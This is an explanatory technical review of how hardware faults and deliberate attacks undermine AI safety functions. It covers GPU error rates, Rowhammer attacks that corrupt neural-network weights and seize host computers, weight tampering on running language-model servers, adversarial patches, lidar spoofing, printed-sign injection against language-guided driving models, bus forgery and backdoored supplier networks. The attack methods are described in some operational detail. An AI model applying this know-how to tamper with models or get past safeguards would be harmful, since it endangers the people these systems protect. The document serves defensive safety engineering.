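In the A100, the weakest hardware component was the system processor, a small processor that takes over some of the main computer's work in controlling the GPU. Over 99 per cent of its errors recurred or left the GPU unusable. In the H100 these errors almost disappeared, and memory became the weak point. An engineer who had relied on the A100 results to decide which part of the H100 to protect would have chosen the wrong one.

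Cui and colleagues credit the improvement to tighter packaging and better driver software. Lighter use may also have helped, because operators linked system-processor errors to heavy machine-learning workloads, and the H100s were busy only about 20 per cent of the time at the time of the first version.

The H100's memory looks worse mainly because there is more of it, 96 gigabytes against 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between uncorrectable errors fell by only about a quarter, to 8.5 million hours. The truck's model weights take up a tenth of a gigabyte. At the H100's rate, 10,000 trucks each running 5,000 hours a year would together have one uncorrectable error in their weights about every 20 months, and the affected truck could stop when its memory reported the error.

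Availability is a poor guide to safety because it does not measure whether a running node gives correct answers. The 99.4 per cent figure corresponds to about nine minutes of downtime a day, cautiously assuming that every critical error takes the node out of service.

The study also cannot cleanly separate hardware faults from software faults. The researchers attributed a job's failure to a GPU error if the error occurred in the 20 seconds before the failure, and they counted 3,359 such jobs. In 3,299 of them, the errors included one from the memory management unit, which controls access to memory. A bug in the user's program can cause the same error.

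### Interruptions in Meta's training clusters

Training a large AI model can require thousands of GPUs working in step, so a fault in one can halt them all. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's new cluster in Ohio, which averaged about 47,000 GPU hours between interruptions while training the company's Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU hours.

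An interruption can be almost any fault, not only a chip failure, that forces the job to stop and return to its last saved state, according to ServerNews's report on Meta's account. The causes are clearer for an earlier job, the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. GPU faults, including faults in the links between GPUs, caused 148 of these, and GPU memory caused 72. Most of the others had causes such as software bugs, network cables and network adapters.

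That is one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU hours, close to the Prometheus figure. GPU and memory faults alone caused one per 97,000 GPU hours.

Memory faults stopped the Llama 3 job once per 295,000 GPU hours, while Delta's H100s had an uncorrectable memory error once per 88,768 GPU hours. Meta counted only faults that stopped the job, whereas Cui and colleagues included errors from which the GPU recovered. Delta's H100s also had somewhat more memory than Meta's. An engineer who used one of these rates without checking what it counted could be wrong by a factor of three.

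The rates also change quickly. According to ServerNews, Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. A year later it had about 11, a 99 per cent drop that hardware wear cannot explain. Eleven a day is one interruption every 17,500 GPU hours, so this figure probably comes from a different date or a broader count than the 47,000.

Many of the early interruptions must have had causes engineers could find and remove, such as unreliable connections, which Meta now looks for with stress tests before a system enters service. Safety engineers would call these systematic failures. The failure rate of a new cluster therefore reflects how well its operators have set it up as much as how reliable its chips are.

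### What the logs leave out

These interruption counts exclude errors that caused no interruption. Silent errors leave no log entry. Delta's logs also omit single-bit memory errors, because the hardware corrects them automatically. Cui and colleagues warn that NVIDIA's driver records errors inconsistently, and they cannot inspect its code to find out why.

Mitra and colleagues therefore call their count of chips that corrupt data a lower bound. They suspect that some platforms have low figures because the tests for them are immature. Better tests would raise the count even if the chips stayed the same, and a company that never tested would report no silent corruption.

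Repeating a random sample of calculations on other hardware could reveal some of what the logs miss. Google's checks on 1 per cent of accelerator running time were similar, but they covered chips already known to be defective. They therefore measure how often those chips make errors and can't be used to estimate how many defective chips remain undetected.

### From data centres to trucks, robots and medical devices

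Chips should fail in much the same ways in a vehicle as in a data centre. The rates may be quite different, with some conditions in a vehicle raising them and others lowering them.

Data-centre chips generate a lot of heat. EE World gives a figure of 1,000 watts for one NVIDIA module, compared with two watts for the small accelerator that Coelho and colleagues tested. Silicon, copper and the surrounding plastic expand by different amounts when heated, which strains the tiny connections between them until some crack. On Delta, repeated heating and cooling was one cause of GPUs losing contact with the rest of the computer.

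A truck's chip heats itself much less than a data-centre chip does, but it may go through many more temperature changes if the truck drives in and out of a cold store all day. Vibration strains the same connections, and a data-centre chip experiences very little of it.

A rate of one chip in a thousand may be too pessimistic for a safety-rated car computer. Makers generally test automotive chips over a wider temperature range than ordinary ones, and Mitra and colleagues note that safety-critical systems often duplicate circuits or add other checks that would be too expensive in a data centre. The rate may be about right for a robot or medical device that uses an ordinary commercial GPU.

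A data-centre chip may run many different programs, so a defect that depends on particular numbers has many chances to cause an error. The truck runs one network all day, so the same defect might never affect it, or might affect it whenever a common object comes into view.

The biggest difference is probably in repair. For one type of Google server, tests before deployment caught only 12 per cent of the defective machines. Google found the rest later through further tests, analysis of suspicious events, and checks in its users' software. Prometheus keeps eight of every 72 GPUs as spares that can take over when others fail. A truck has no such support unless its maker provides it, so a defective chip could stay in service for years. A hospital scanner's working conditions are more like a data centre's, but a hospital with three scanners has too few to recognise a pattern of rare errors.

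None of these fleet records covers safety-rated automotive computers, robots or medical devices. To fill the gap, a manufacturer would have to publish the number of devices in service, their operating hours and temperatures, and the number of wrong outputs it found by repeating calculations on other hardware. By the same calculation as for the beam tests, the fleet of 10,000 trucks would have to run for six years without a dangerous silent error to show a rate below 10 FIT, and the result would be valid only if the trucks could detect such an error.

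## Attack experiments on AI memory and servers

Fleet records cover accidental faults. An attacker can do more damage with far fewer faults by targeting the few bits in a neural network that matter far more than the rest. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, two chosen bit flips usually crashed the car.

Those researchers edited the bits directly in a simulation. Since 2025, other teams have changed bits on real graphics cards and servers, though each attack needs some access to the machine.

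### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row dozens of times a second. Each time a program opens a row to read it, cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If the program opens the row often enough between refreshes, the bit in a weak cell nearby flips. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found in *GPUHammer* that flipping a bit on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, took at least 12,300 openings.

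The attacking program never writes to the data it damages, so write permissions do not stop it. It can run with an ordinary user's rights, but it must run on the same GPU as the victim, and the victim's data must occupy a weak spot near memory rows that the attacker can read. Cloud companies sometimes create these conditions by letting several customers take turns on one GPU. The GPU in the warehouse truck is not rented out, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it, perhaps inside a supplier's diagnostic tool.

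### GPUHammer and the top exponent bit

Lin and colleagues produced eight bit flips in four banks (sections) of the A6000's memory, with ECC switched off. They used four of them to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. In this format, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

For each flip, the team made 50 attempts per network, moving the network's data each time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table shows the worst result for ResNet50, which was 80.26 per cent accurate before the attack.

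| Bit that flipped | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit (first weak cell) | 0.08% |
| Top exponent bit (second weak cell) | 0.02% |
| Lowest fraction bit | 80.24% |
| A higher fraction bit | 80.24% |

Guessing at random among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent accuracy. The attackers did not need to study a network to find a vulnerable weight. With one of the two exponent flips, they needed eight attempts on average to remove over 99 per cent of the networks' accuracy. A random flip in a 16-bit weight would hit the top exponent bit only one time in 16.

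The damage depended heavily on the number format. With 32-bit weights, none of the team's flips hit the top exponent bit, so the damage was limited. The truck's network uses 8-bit integers, so a single flip would also be much less likely to ruin it, unless the flip hit a shared scale factor.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to switch on ECC. ECC would have corrected all eight flips, since each was in a different row. On the A6000 it takes up about 6 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent, which gives operators a reason to leave it off.

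### GPUBreach and control of the host

GPUHammer could damage only data that happened to lie on a weak cell. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later attack by an overlapping team at the University of Toronto, removed that limit. Each program on a GPU uses its own memory addresses, which a page table translates into physical locations. The GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as ordinary data. By corrupting an entry in their own program's table, the researchers could read and change anything in the GPU's memory.

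They then disabled one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which all five classifiers used. This cut the classifiers' accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without altering any weights, and changed their running times by less than 7 per cent.

The attack depended on choosing the right instruction. The library contained more than 5,000 instructions of the relevant kind, and 1,000 random attempts over 24 hours found none that damaged every network. A systematic search on one network found such an instruction in under two hours, and the same change worked on the other four. A checksum of the truck's network weights would not detect this attack, and storing the weights as integers would probably not prevent it.

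Lin and colleagues also took control of the host, the computer that contains the GPU. The GPU's driver runs on the host with full privileges and accepted many values from the GPU without checking them. The team falsified those values to obtain administrator rights. The attack worked even with the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, switched on. GDDRHammer, another team's 2026 attack, needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

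On the truck, an attacker who controlled the host would also control the software that turns a person's score into a brake command, and any monitor running on the same computer. A separate safety controller with its own memory would be much harder to reach.

Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU and keep page tables away from ordinary data. Their attack did not work with ECC on, but they found two cloud providers that rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

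### How three flips can pass for one

The usual ECC corrects one bit flip and detects two. A very small code can do the same by storing each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The table shows what happens to a stored 0.

| Flips | Memory contains | Value returned | Error log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0000 | 0 | Nothing |
| One | 0001 | 0 | Corrected error |
| Two | 0011 | None | Uncorrectable error |
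| Three | 0111 | 1 | Corrected error |

If two bits of a stored 0000 flip, the result is equally far from 0000 and 1111, so the memory can only report an error. If three bits flip, the result is one flip from 1111 and three from 0000. The correction rule chooses 1111, because single flips are normally far more common, and changes the remaining 0 to a 1. All four bits are then wrong, but the log records a successful repair.

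Real codes use far fewer extra bits but have the same weakness. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four places, so three flips can leave one pattern a single flip away from another.

### GPUThor and memory with ECC

Earlier GPU attacks produced too few flips to get three in one block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the memory much more intensively. On four workstation cards with ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. On the weakest card, an A5000, a bit flipped about once a second, whereas the truck's weight memory, at the rate assumed earlier, has one natural flip every 17 months.

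Many of these flips fell close together. In four banks on each card, the team found 387 16-byte blocks with two flips and two blocks with three, both on the A5000. The team counted these errors with ECC off to estimate what ECC would have to handle, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says that they occurred with ECC on.

The team could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair. They also caused one triple flip that ECC miscorrected. As in the four-bit example, the hardware flipped a fourth bit and counted the event as a corrected error.

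NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, so the team inferred that 8 check bits protect each block of 128 data bits. That can't be exactly right if the code detects every double flip, since a block of that size would need at least 9 check bits. The observed miscorrection does not depend on this detail.

Each uncorrectable error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. The attack caused about one such error an hour, which is enough to keep halting a warehouse truck. After each error, the card also replaces the damaged memory row with a spare. On the A6000, one bank ran out of spares within 18 hours, which makes the card defective under NVIDIA's returns policy. A maintenance team could easily blame wear, fit a new card and send the truck back to work with the malicious program still on board.

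Detecting an error did not always stop the attack either. After an uncorrectable error, programs on the GPU could keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues used this interval to gain administrator rights on the host when the IOMMU was off. The silent triple flip gave them the same rights with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took them about four days, but they could then take control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes.

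The truck has 1.5 seconds to react, so 10 milliseconds is harmless for its braking. A check can therefore be fast enough for a random fault but too slow for an attack.

### What happens to the coverage claim

In the worked example for the truck, ECC had a diagnostic coverage of 99.9 per cent, which reduced 800 FIT of dangerous flips to 0.8. GPUThor's results seem to support a higher figure. The flips on the four cards damaged about 188,000 blocks, and ECC should have corrected or detected the damage in all but the two blocks with triple flips. If every damaged block counts equally, the coverage is 99.999 per cent.

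That average does not apply when an attacker can target one of the two. Once attackers have found a block that ECC miscorrects, they can trigger the same error repeatedly, and coverage for that error is zero. If only 1 per cent of dangerous flips came from such a block, average coverage would fall from 99.9 to 98.9 per cent and the memory's contribution would rise from 0.8 to 8.8 FIT. Adding the accelerator's 5 FIT would bring the total to 13.8 FIT, above the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D. Nobody can justify the 1 per cent, or any other figure, because attacks have no stable rate.

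The calculation can still use the 99.9 per cent figure for random bit flips. The safety case then needs separate evidence that ECC is switched on and that no untrusted program can run on the same GPU.

NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, the company now recommends ECC together with an IOMMU and says that ECC alone is not a complete defence. It also advises operators to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and resets. A driver update does not fully solve the problem. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes, and memory that counts how often a program opens each row so it can refresh neighbouring rows in time. Both would require new hardware, but a truck bought today may stay in service for ten years.

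### Altered weights in a running server

A Rowhammer attacker has to work with whichever memory cells happen to be weak. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a more direct method, which changed a language model's weights while the model was running on an NVIDIA platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one model then gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign that anything had changed.

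The attacker needs network access to either the server's data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles networking and other background work, or its baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory from the DPU. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes taking over an NVIDIA BlueField 3 DPU and attacking the host's memory from it, which may be part of the same method.

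NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts whom CNN consulted, agreed that the method is essentially the same as other direct memory access attacks, and he saw no reason to doubt the results. For a safety engineer, the age of the method matters less than the settings it depends on, which someone has to check on every machine and again after each update.

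CNN's report shows that such tampering is possible, but not how precise or reliable it is, because it omits how many weights Eclypsium changed and how often the attack worked. However, the altered models gave plausible answers, whereas GPUHammer reduced its networks' accuracy to the level of guessing, which a short test would reveal. A comparable change to the truck's network might make it miss only people in a certain colour of jacket, which a general accuracy test could easily overlook.

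ECC does not protect a weight from being altered by a device that writes to memory through the normal route. The memory controller calculates new check bits for the new data, so the altered weight and its check bits agree and ECC detects no error.

### From a workstation card to a vehicle computer

The four cards on which GPUThor worked all use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on several other NVIDIA cards, including the A10, L4, L40, A30 and RTX 4090, and GPUHammer produced none on the A100, a data-centre GPU. Some of these cards also use GDDR6, so memory type alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The unaffected cards may have memory that is more resistant to flips or better built-in defences, or they may be vulnerable only to a different attack pattern.

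Vehicle computers typically use LPDDR, a low-power memory that the main processor and the GPU share. None of the three Toronto papers tests such a computer, but these computers may also be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which bits in LPDDR4 flipped after 4,800 openings of a row, compared with 12,300 for the A6000. They also cite an older attack that used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in shared LPDDR memory. However, an attack written for one type of memory does not necessarily work on another, and an automotive computer may have extra protection.

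The truck's best defence is probably that an attacker must run a program on its computer to use Rowhammer. A cloud GPU runs strangers' programs, whereas a safety computer should run only software that its maker has approved. An attacker with full control of the truck's computer would not need Rowhammer, because they could replace the weights directly. Rowhammer is most useful to an attacker who controls a minor program and wants to reach a more important one. A truck that runs its person detector and a supplier's route-planning program on the same GPU is therefore more exposed than one whose detector has its own chip and memory.

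The GPUThor team planned to publish its attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web, but the release is unconfirmed. Published code would help a truck maker test its own hardware, although someone would have to adapt it to a different chip and memory. It would also save an attacker much of the researchers' work.

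## Attack experiments through sensors, networks and updates

An attacker can defeat the warehouse truck's safety function without disturbing its AI chip, in ways that error-correcting memory does not detect. The attacker can feed the chip a false image, stop its correct result from reaching the brake, or replace the approved neural network with another one.

### Hiding a pedestrian from lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The truck has only a camera, but many self-driving vehicles rely heavily on lidar, and the most realistic sensor tests have targeted it. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that follows a moving car's lidar and overwrites its signals with a stronger laser. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. A person drove the car at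 up to 60 km/h on a private road, while a pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane.

The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The Hesai lidar has pulse fingerprinting, which helps it recognise its own pulses, and the researchers designed a separate attack to get past this feature.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked |
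|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The car needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so the attack on the Livox lidar lasted long enough to cause a collision. The Hesai results are harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack, so the attack made no visible difference.

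Since a person was driving, these runs measured detection, not braking. In separate tests, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it at no more than 5 km/h under attack. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle brake from 15 km/h and stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted, although this method works only on lidars with a predictable scanning pattern. The warehouse truck travels at 7.2 km/h, so these slow tests are closer to its situation than the faster ones.

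Electromagnetic interference, like lasers, can disturb a lidar. Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) summarises experiments on five commercial lidars in which researchers used such interference to add false points, remove real ones or switch the sensor off. A truck should easily detect a dead sensor and stop. Missing points are more dangerous because the rest of the scene can still look normal.

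### Sign-reading systems in commercial cars

Printed patterns cost much less than a laser that tracks vehicles. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published patterns could hide stop signs and speed limit signs from commercial cars. They used four of five listed cars, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry on the list, but do not say which four. They drove each car towards a sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) in bright sun, starting about 50 metres away.

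The experiment covered 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, with three trials of each. Two combinations, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car, worked in every trial, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the patterns.

Three failures out of three are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail all three times in about one case out of 20. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that the patterns do not work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so the test does not show how a car would have braked.

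Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, these cars still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past the place where it had stood. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. When the researchers allowed for this, the calculated success rates of some published attacks fell from 50–90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less.

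But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car that the two patterns fooled has memory. The attackers designed the patterns using publicly available networks, and many probably failed because the cars use different networks.

### From one bad frame to a missed stop

The truck cannot rely on where a person was a minute ago, because people move. But it can combine detections over a short time, and the rule for combining them matters. Suppose a printed pattern hides a person in 90 per cent of frames, and the truck has 30 frames to start braking. If frames are independent and one detection is enough to trigger the brake, the chance that the pattern hides the person in all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

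Suppose a different pattern creates a false person in only 10 per cent of frames. The chance of at least one false detection in 30 frames is then 96 per cent. Requiring three detections in a row before a stop would cut the chance of a false stop to about 2.5 per cent, but it would also raise the success rate of the hiding pattern from 4 to 97.5 per cent. Real frames resemble one another, so a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, and the rule would change both rates less than these figures suggest.

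RSAC's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks* describes a demonstration in which false images shown for a fraction of a second caused sudden braking or false warnings in a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 driver-assistance system.

Hiding an object usually requires a sustained attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, that tracking software tolerates occasional missed detections. The false or missing object must also be close enough to the vehicle to affect its next move, which makes the attack harder because a nearby object fills more of the image and returns more lidar points. In one experiment they cite, sustaining an error for six frames was substantially harder than causing it once.

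In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested persistence in a driving simulator. They disguised a stop-sign pattern as a flower and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, although the pattern influenced the car's detection network. Two people standing still, each wearing half the pattern, also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it came to a full stop in up to half the runs.

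An attacker can also exploit object tracking. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern looks different from different angles, so a passing car's software places the object further to one side in each frame. In one example, the apparent shift grew from 0.31 to 0.63 and then 0.91 metres. Smooth movement normally distinguishes a real object from a glitch, so the tracker treated this steady shift as an object moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard.

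*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the truck's task. Researchers fixed an A4 sheet with a printed pattern to a pedestrian's chest and filmed it with a phone from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The paper reports a strong effect on object detectors. The test did not include pedestrian tracking or braking, so it does not show whether a truck would have stopped.

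### Combining a camera with lidar

If the truck had a lidar as well as its camera, its maker would need a rule for when only one of them detects a person. If the truck brakes when either does, an attacker has to deceive both to cause a missed stop but only one to cause a false stop. If it brakes only when both do, the reverse is true. The first rule is clearly better for a machine that can stand still safely, but the choice is harder for a car on a motorway.

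There is little evidence on how well systems that combine sensors resist attack. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against such a system. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that makes the camera and lidar both report a false object in the same place. The paper simulates the attack by inserting an image patch and matching lidar points into the data. This tests the software that combines the sensor data, but it assumes that an attacker could align both signals on a moving vehicle.

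Some newer vehicles use models that also interpret language, which gives attackers another way to mislead them. The Decoder reports that printed signs misled a robot vehicle more than 87 per cent of the time in physical tests. The model identified an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but continued because a sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". In *ReasonBreak* (2026), attacks on the planned path of two driving models that reason before acting succeeded in 72 and 48 per cent of closed-loop tests, where the model's actions affect its later inputs. The truck's person detector takes no instructions from text, so it does not have this weakness.

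### Forged and altered messages

Suppose the camera and network both work and the computer sends a brake command. Many vehicles carry such commands on a shared cable called a CAN bus. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that messages on this bus have no authentication. Any device on the cable can therefore send a message that appears to come from another.

*Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) describes a device placed between an industrial controller and the drive that sets a motor's speed. The device changes both the speed commands sent to the drive and the speed reported back to the controller. The attacker needs physical access to the cable but no password. To make the false reports convincing, they must estimate how the motor responds.

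On the truck, this could cause a collision without altering the brake command. If an attacker secretly doubled the truck's speed, its stopping distance under the same braking force would grow from 2 metres to about 8, too far to avoid hitting a person 5 metres ahead. The computer would still calculate that it had 1.5 seconds to react.

False messages between vehicles can have similar effects. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated a stationary car that sent messages giving a false speed. In response, the car behind accelerated from 0.57 metres per second and hit it at 6.57 metres per second. The result depends on how much the following car relies on the messages. A warehouse truck that used other trucks' reports to plan its route, but never to overrule its own person detector, would be much less exposed.

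Causing a false stop takes less skill. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-35226* (2026) describes a flaw in CODESYS software for industrial controllers. Anyone on the same part of the network can make the controller stop its program by sending malformed data, without logging in. The stop is controlled, so the truck would probably come to rest safely, but the attacker could repeat the attack.

### Checksums and message authentication

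Safety engineers have long protected messages against accidents. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution* lists four such measures in PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages in factories. Each message has a consecutive number and must arrive within a time limit. A codename identifies the sender and receiver, and a checksum reveals corrupted data.

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the message with a known formula. If interference changes a "brake" message, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum. Message authentication prevents this by adding a secret key to the calculation. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a valid code for a false message, and if the code also covers the message number, they cannot pass off an old message as new.

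Even with authentication, an attacker can block the brake command by cutting the cable or flooding the network. The brake controller therefore also needs to stop the truck by itself if no valid message arrives within a time limit. With both measures, an attack that would have caused a missed stop causes a false stop instead. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a wireless emergency stop that combines them, using a cryptographic code as well as the usual safety checks.

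The protection also has to cover the right part of the network. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFINET Security* describes three options. "Secure Cell" isolates a group of machines, "Secure Access" encrypts traffic that enters the group from outside, and "Secure Realtime" protects messages within it. Only Secure Realtime would stop a device that someone has attached to a cable beside the motor. *Why Secure Industrial Communication Depends on Deployment as well as Protocols* (2026), a joint statement by the OPC Foundation and other industry bodies, states that a secure protocol does not help if operators deploy it badly.

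A compromised component can send false data with a valid authentication code because it holds the key. Software that looks for unusual values may also miss the false data. In tests on a lane-keeping system, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) found that monitors seldom flagged false sensor data that closely imitated normal readings.

### Signed updates and secure boot

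The truck's maker will occasionally send it a retrained network. To sign the update, the maker calculates a fingerprint of the file and processes it with a private key. The truck uses the maker's public key to check that the fingerprint is genuine and matches the file. If someone changes even one weight in transit, the check fails and the truck keeps its old network.

Secure boot repeats this kind of check whenever the truck starts. A small program that nobody can alter checks the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after it. The chain protects the person detector only if it includes the weights file, which a designer may treat as mere data. It does not detect changes made after start-up, such as those from the memory attacks on running servers. A valid signature also does not prove that a file is current, so the truck should reject old versions with known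 flaws, even though the maker signed them.

Someone with physical access may be able to disrupt the check itself. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reviews ten published attacks on vehicle electronics. In one, an electromagnetic pulse interfered with the password check that guards a control unit's boot mode. In another, from 2025, pulses and brief voltage changes compromised all three subsystems of an electric car's computer. All ten attacks succeeded, but the review includes no products that resisted attack, so it cannot show how common the weakness is.

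### Stolen keys and compromised suppliers

A signature proves that someone with the private key approved a file, but not that the file is safe. If a thief has the maker's key, the truck will accept a network the thief has signed. *Nope S7ill Not Secure*, a 2024 study of Siemens industrial controllers, describes how researchers obtained a controller's private key from the controller itself. With it they could impersonate the controller and install a malicious program while operators saw normal readings. The experiment shows how much protection a system loses when a private key leaks, although this key identified a controller and was not the maker's update key.

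Signing does not protect against a supplier who delivers a bad network. Someone who can alter the training data or the finished weights might produce a network that detects everyone except people in a certain colour of jacket. If the maker did not find this flaw in testing, it would sign the network. The truck would then fail to detect a person even though all the signatures were valid and no bits had been corrupted.

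*What Would Trojans Do?* (Pajic, 2023) studies malicious code inside the cameras and lidars of self-driving vehicles. The code has only partial information about the scene and must keep the sensor's data in the expected format. Authentication on the cable would not detect the attack, because the data would still come from the right sensor.

### Access needed and number of trucks affected

| Route | Access needed | Possible missed stop | Possible false stop | Trucks affected |
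|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A clear path to the camera or lidar | A pattern hides a person | A false person appears | Those that pass the spot |
| Messages inside a truck | The wiring or a connected component | The truck moves faster than it reports | Someone blocks the brake messages | Usually one |
| Messages across a site | A connection to the site's network | A false report conceals another truck | Malformed data halts a controller | Those on the site |
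| Updates | The signing key, or control of a supplier's work | A new network ignores some people | A new network detects people in empty aisles | Possibly the whole fleet |

Sensor attacks require the least access to the truck but the most physical presence near it. Attackers can share a pattern that works, but someone has to put it up in each warehouse. The laser attack needs a device at every location, aimed at one lidar at a time.

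An attack on one truck's wiring can also put other trucks at risk if the attacker extracts a secret that all the trucks share. Giving each truck its own message keys limits this danger. Machines can infect one another without a central update server. *Rogue7*, an earlier study of Siemens controllers, cites a demonstration of a worm that spread from one controller to the next.

Disabling remote updates would remove attackers' quickest route to the whole fleet, but it would also leave known flaws in place for longer. Attackers can also cause that delay by blocking updates. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) reports a shielded test in which a false mobile base station cut a Tesla off from the service that delivers its software updates. This attacker must be near the car, whereas someone who steals an update key could be anywhere. Separate message keys do not protect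 against a stolen update key, because every truck has to accept the same maker's signature.

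## Incidents in which a system in service was affected

Researchers know when they have introduced a fault in an experiment, but in service someone has to notice the problem, find its cause, and decide when the system is fit to use again. Two of the four cases below, a refinery's safety controllers and an airliner's flight-control computers, involved safety functions but no AI. The other two involved AI systems, Tesla's car computers and Anthropic's language models, but neither company describes an AI safety function that failed to protect someone.

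### Triton and the refinery that shut itself down

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. These Schneider Electric Triconex controllers halt the process when conditions become unsafe. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), the attackers had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the controllers. The refinery had not properly separated its safety network from its other networks, and poor security practices left the controllers open to reprogramming.

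The attackers' malware, known as Triton, was disguised as Schneider Electric's own program for analysing the controllers' logs. It exploited a previously unknown flaw that let the attackers write two bytes of their choice into memory. With this they could gain full privileges and change the controller's firmware (its built-in software) while the controller was running.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of one alleged attacker. According to the indictment, the conspirators designed Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal. In the terms used for the warehouse truck, they wanted a missed stop but got two false stops, because the malware twice caused a fault that made the safety system shut the refinery down. CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting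 Industrial Control Systems* quotes the security company FireEye, which found that the controller's redundant processors had failed a check on their program code.

The check limited the harm, but the incident is weak evidence that such checks stop attackers, because the shutdown was apparently the attackers' mistake and a more careful attack might have passed the check. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that Triton can cause physical damage.

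The refinery's support staff did not at first recognise the failures as an attack. The company called in security specialists only after repeated failures, so it presumably restarted the plant after the first shutdown with the attackers still in its network. Little is publicly known about how the refinery recovered. Schneider Electric disclosed the flaw in late 2017 and advised other customers on protecting their controllers.

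### The A320 that pitched down

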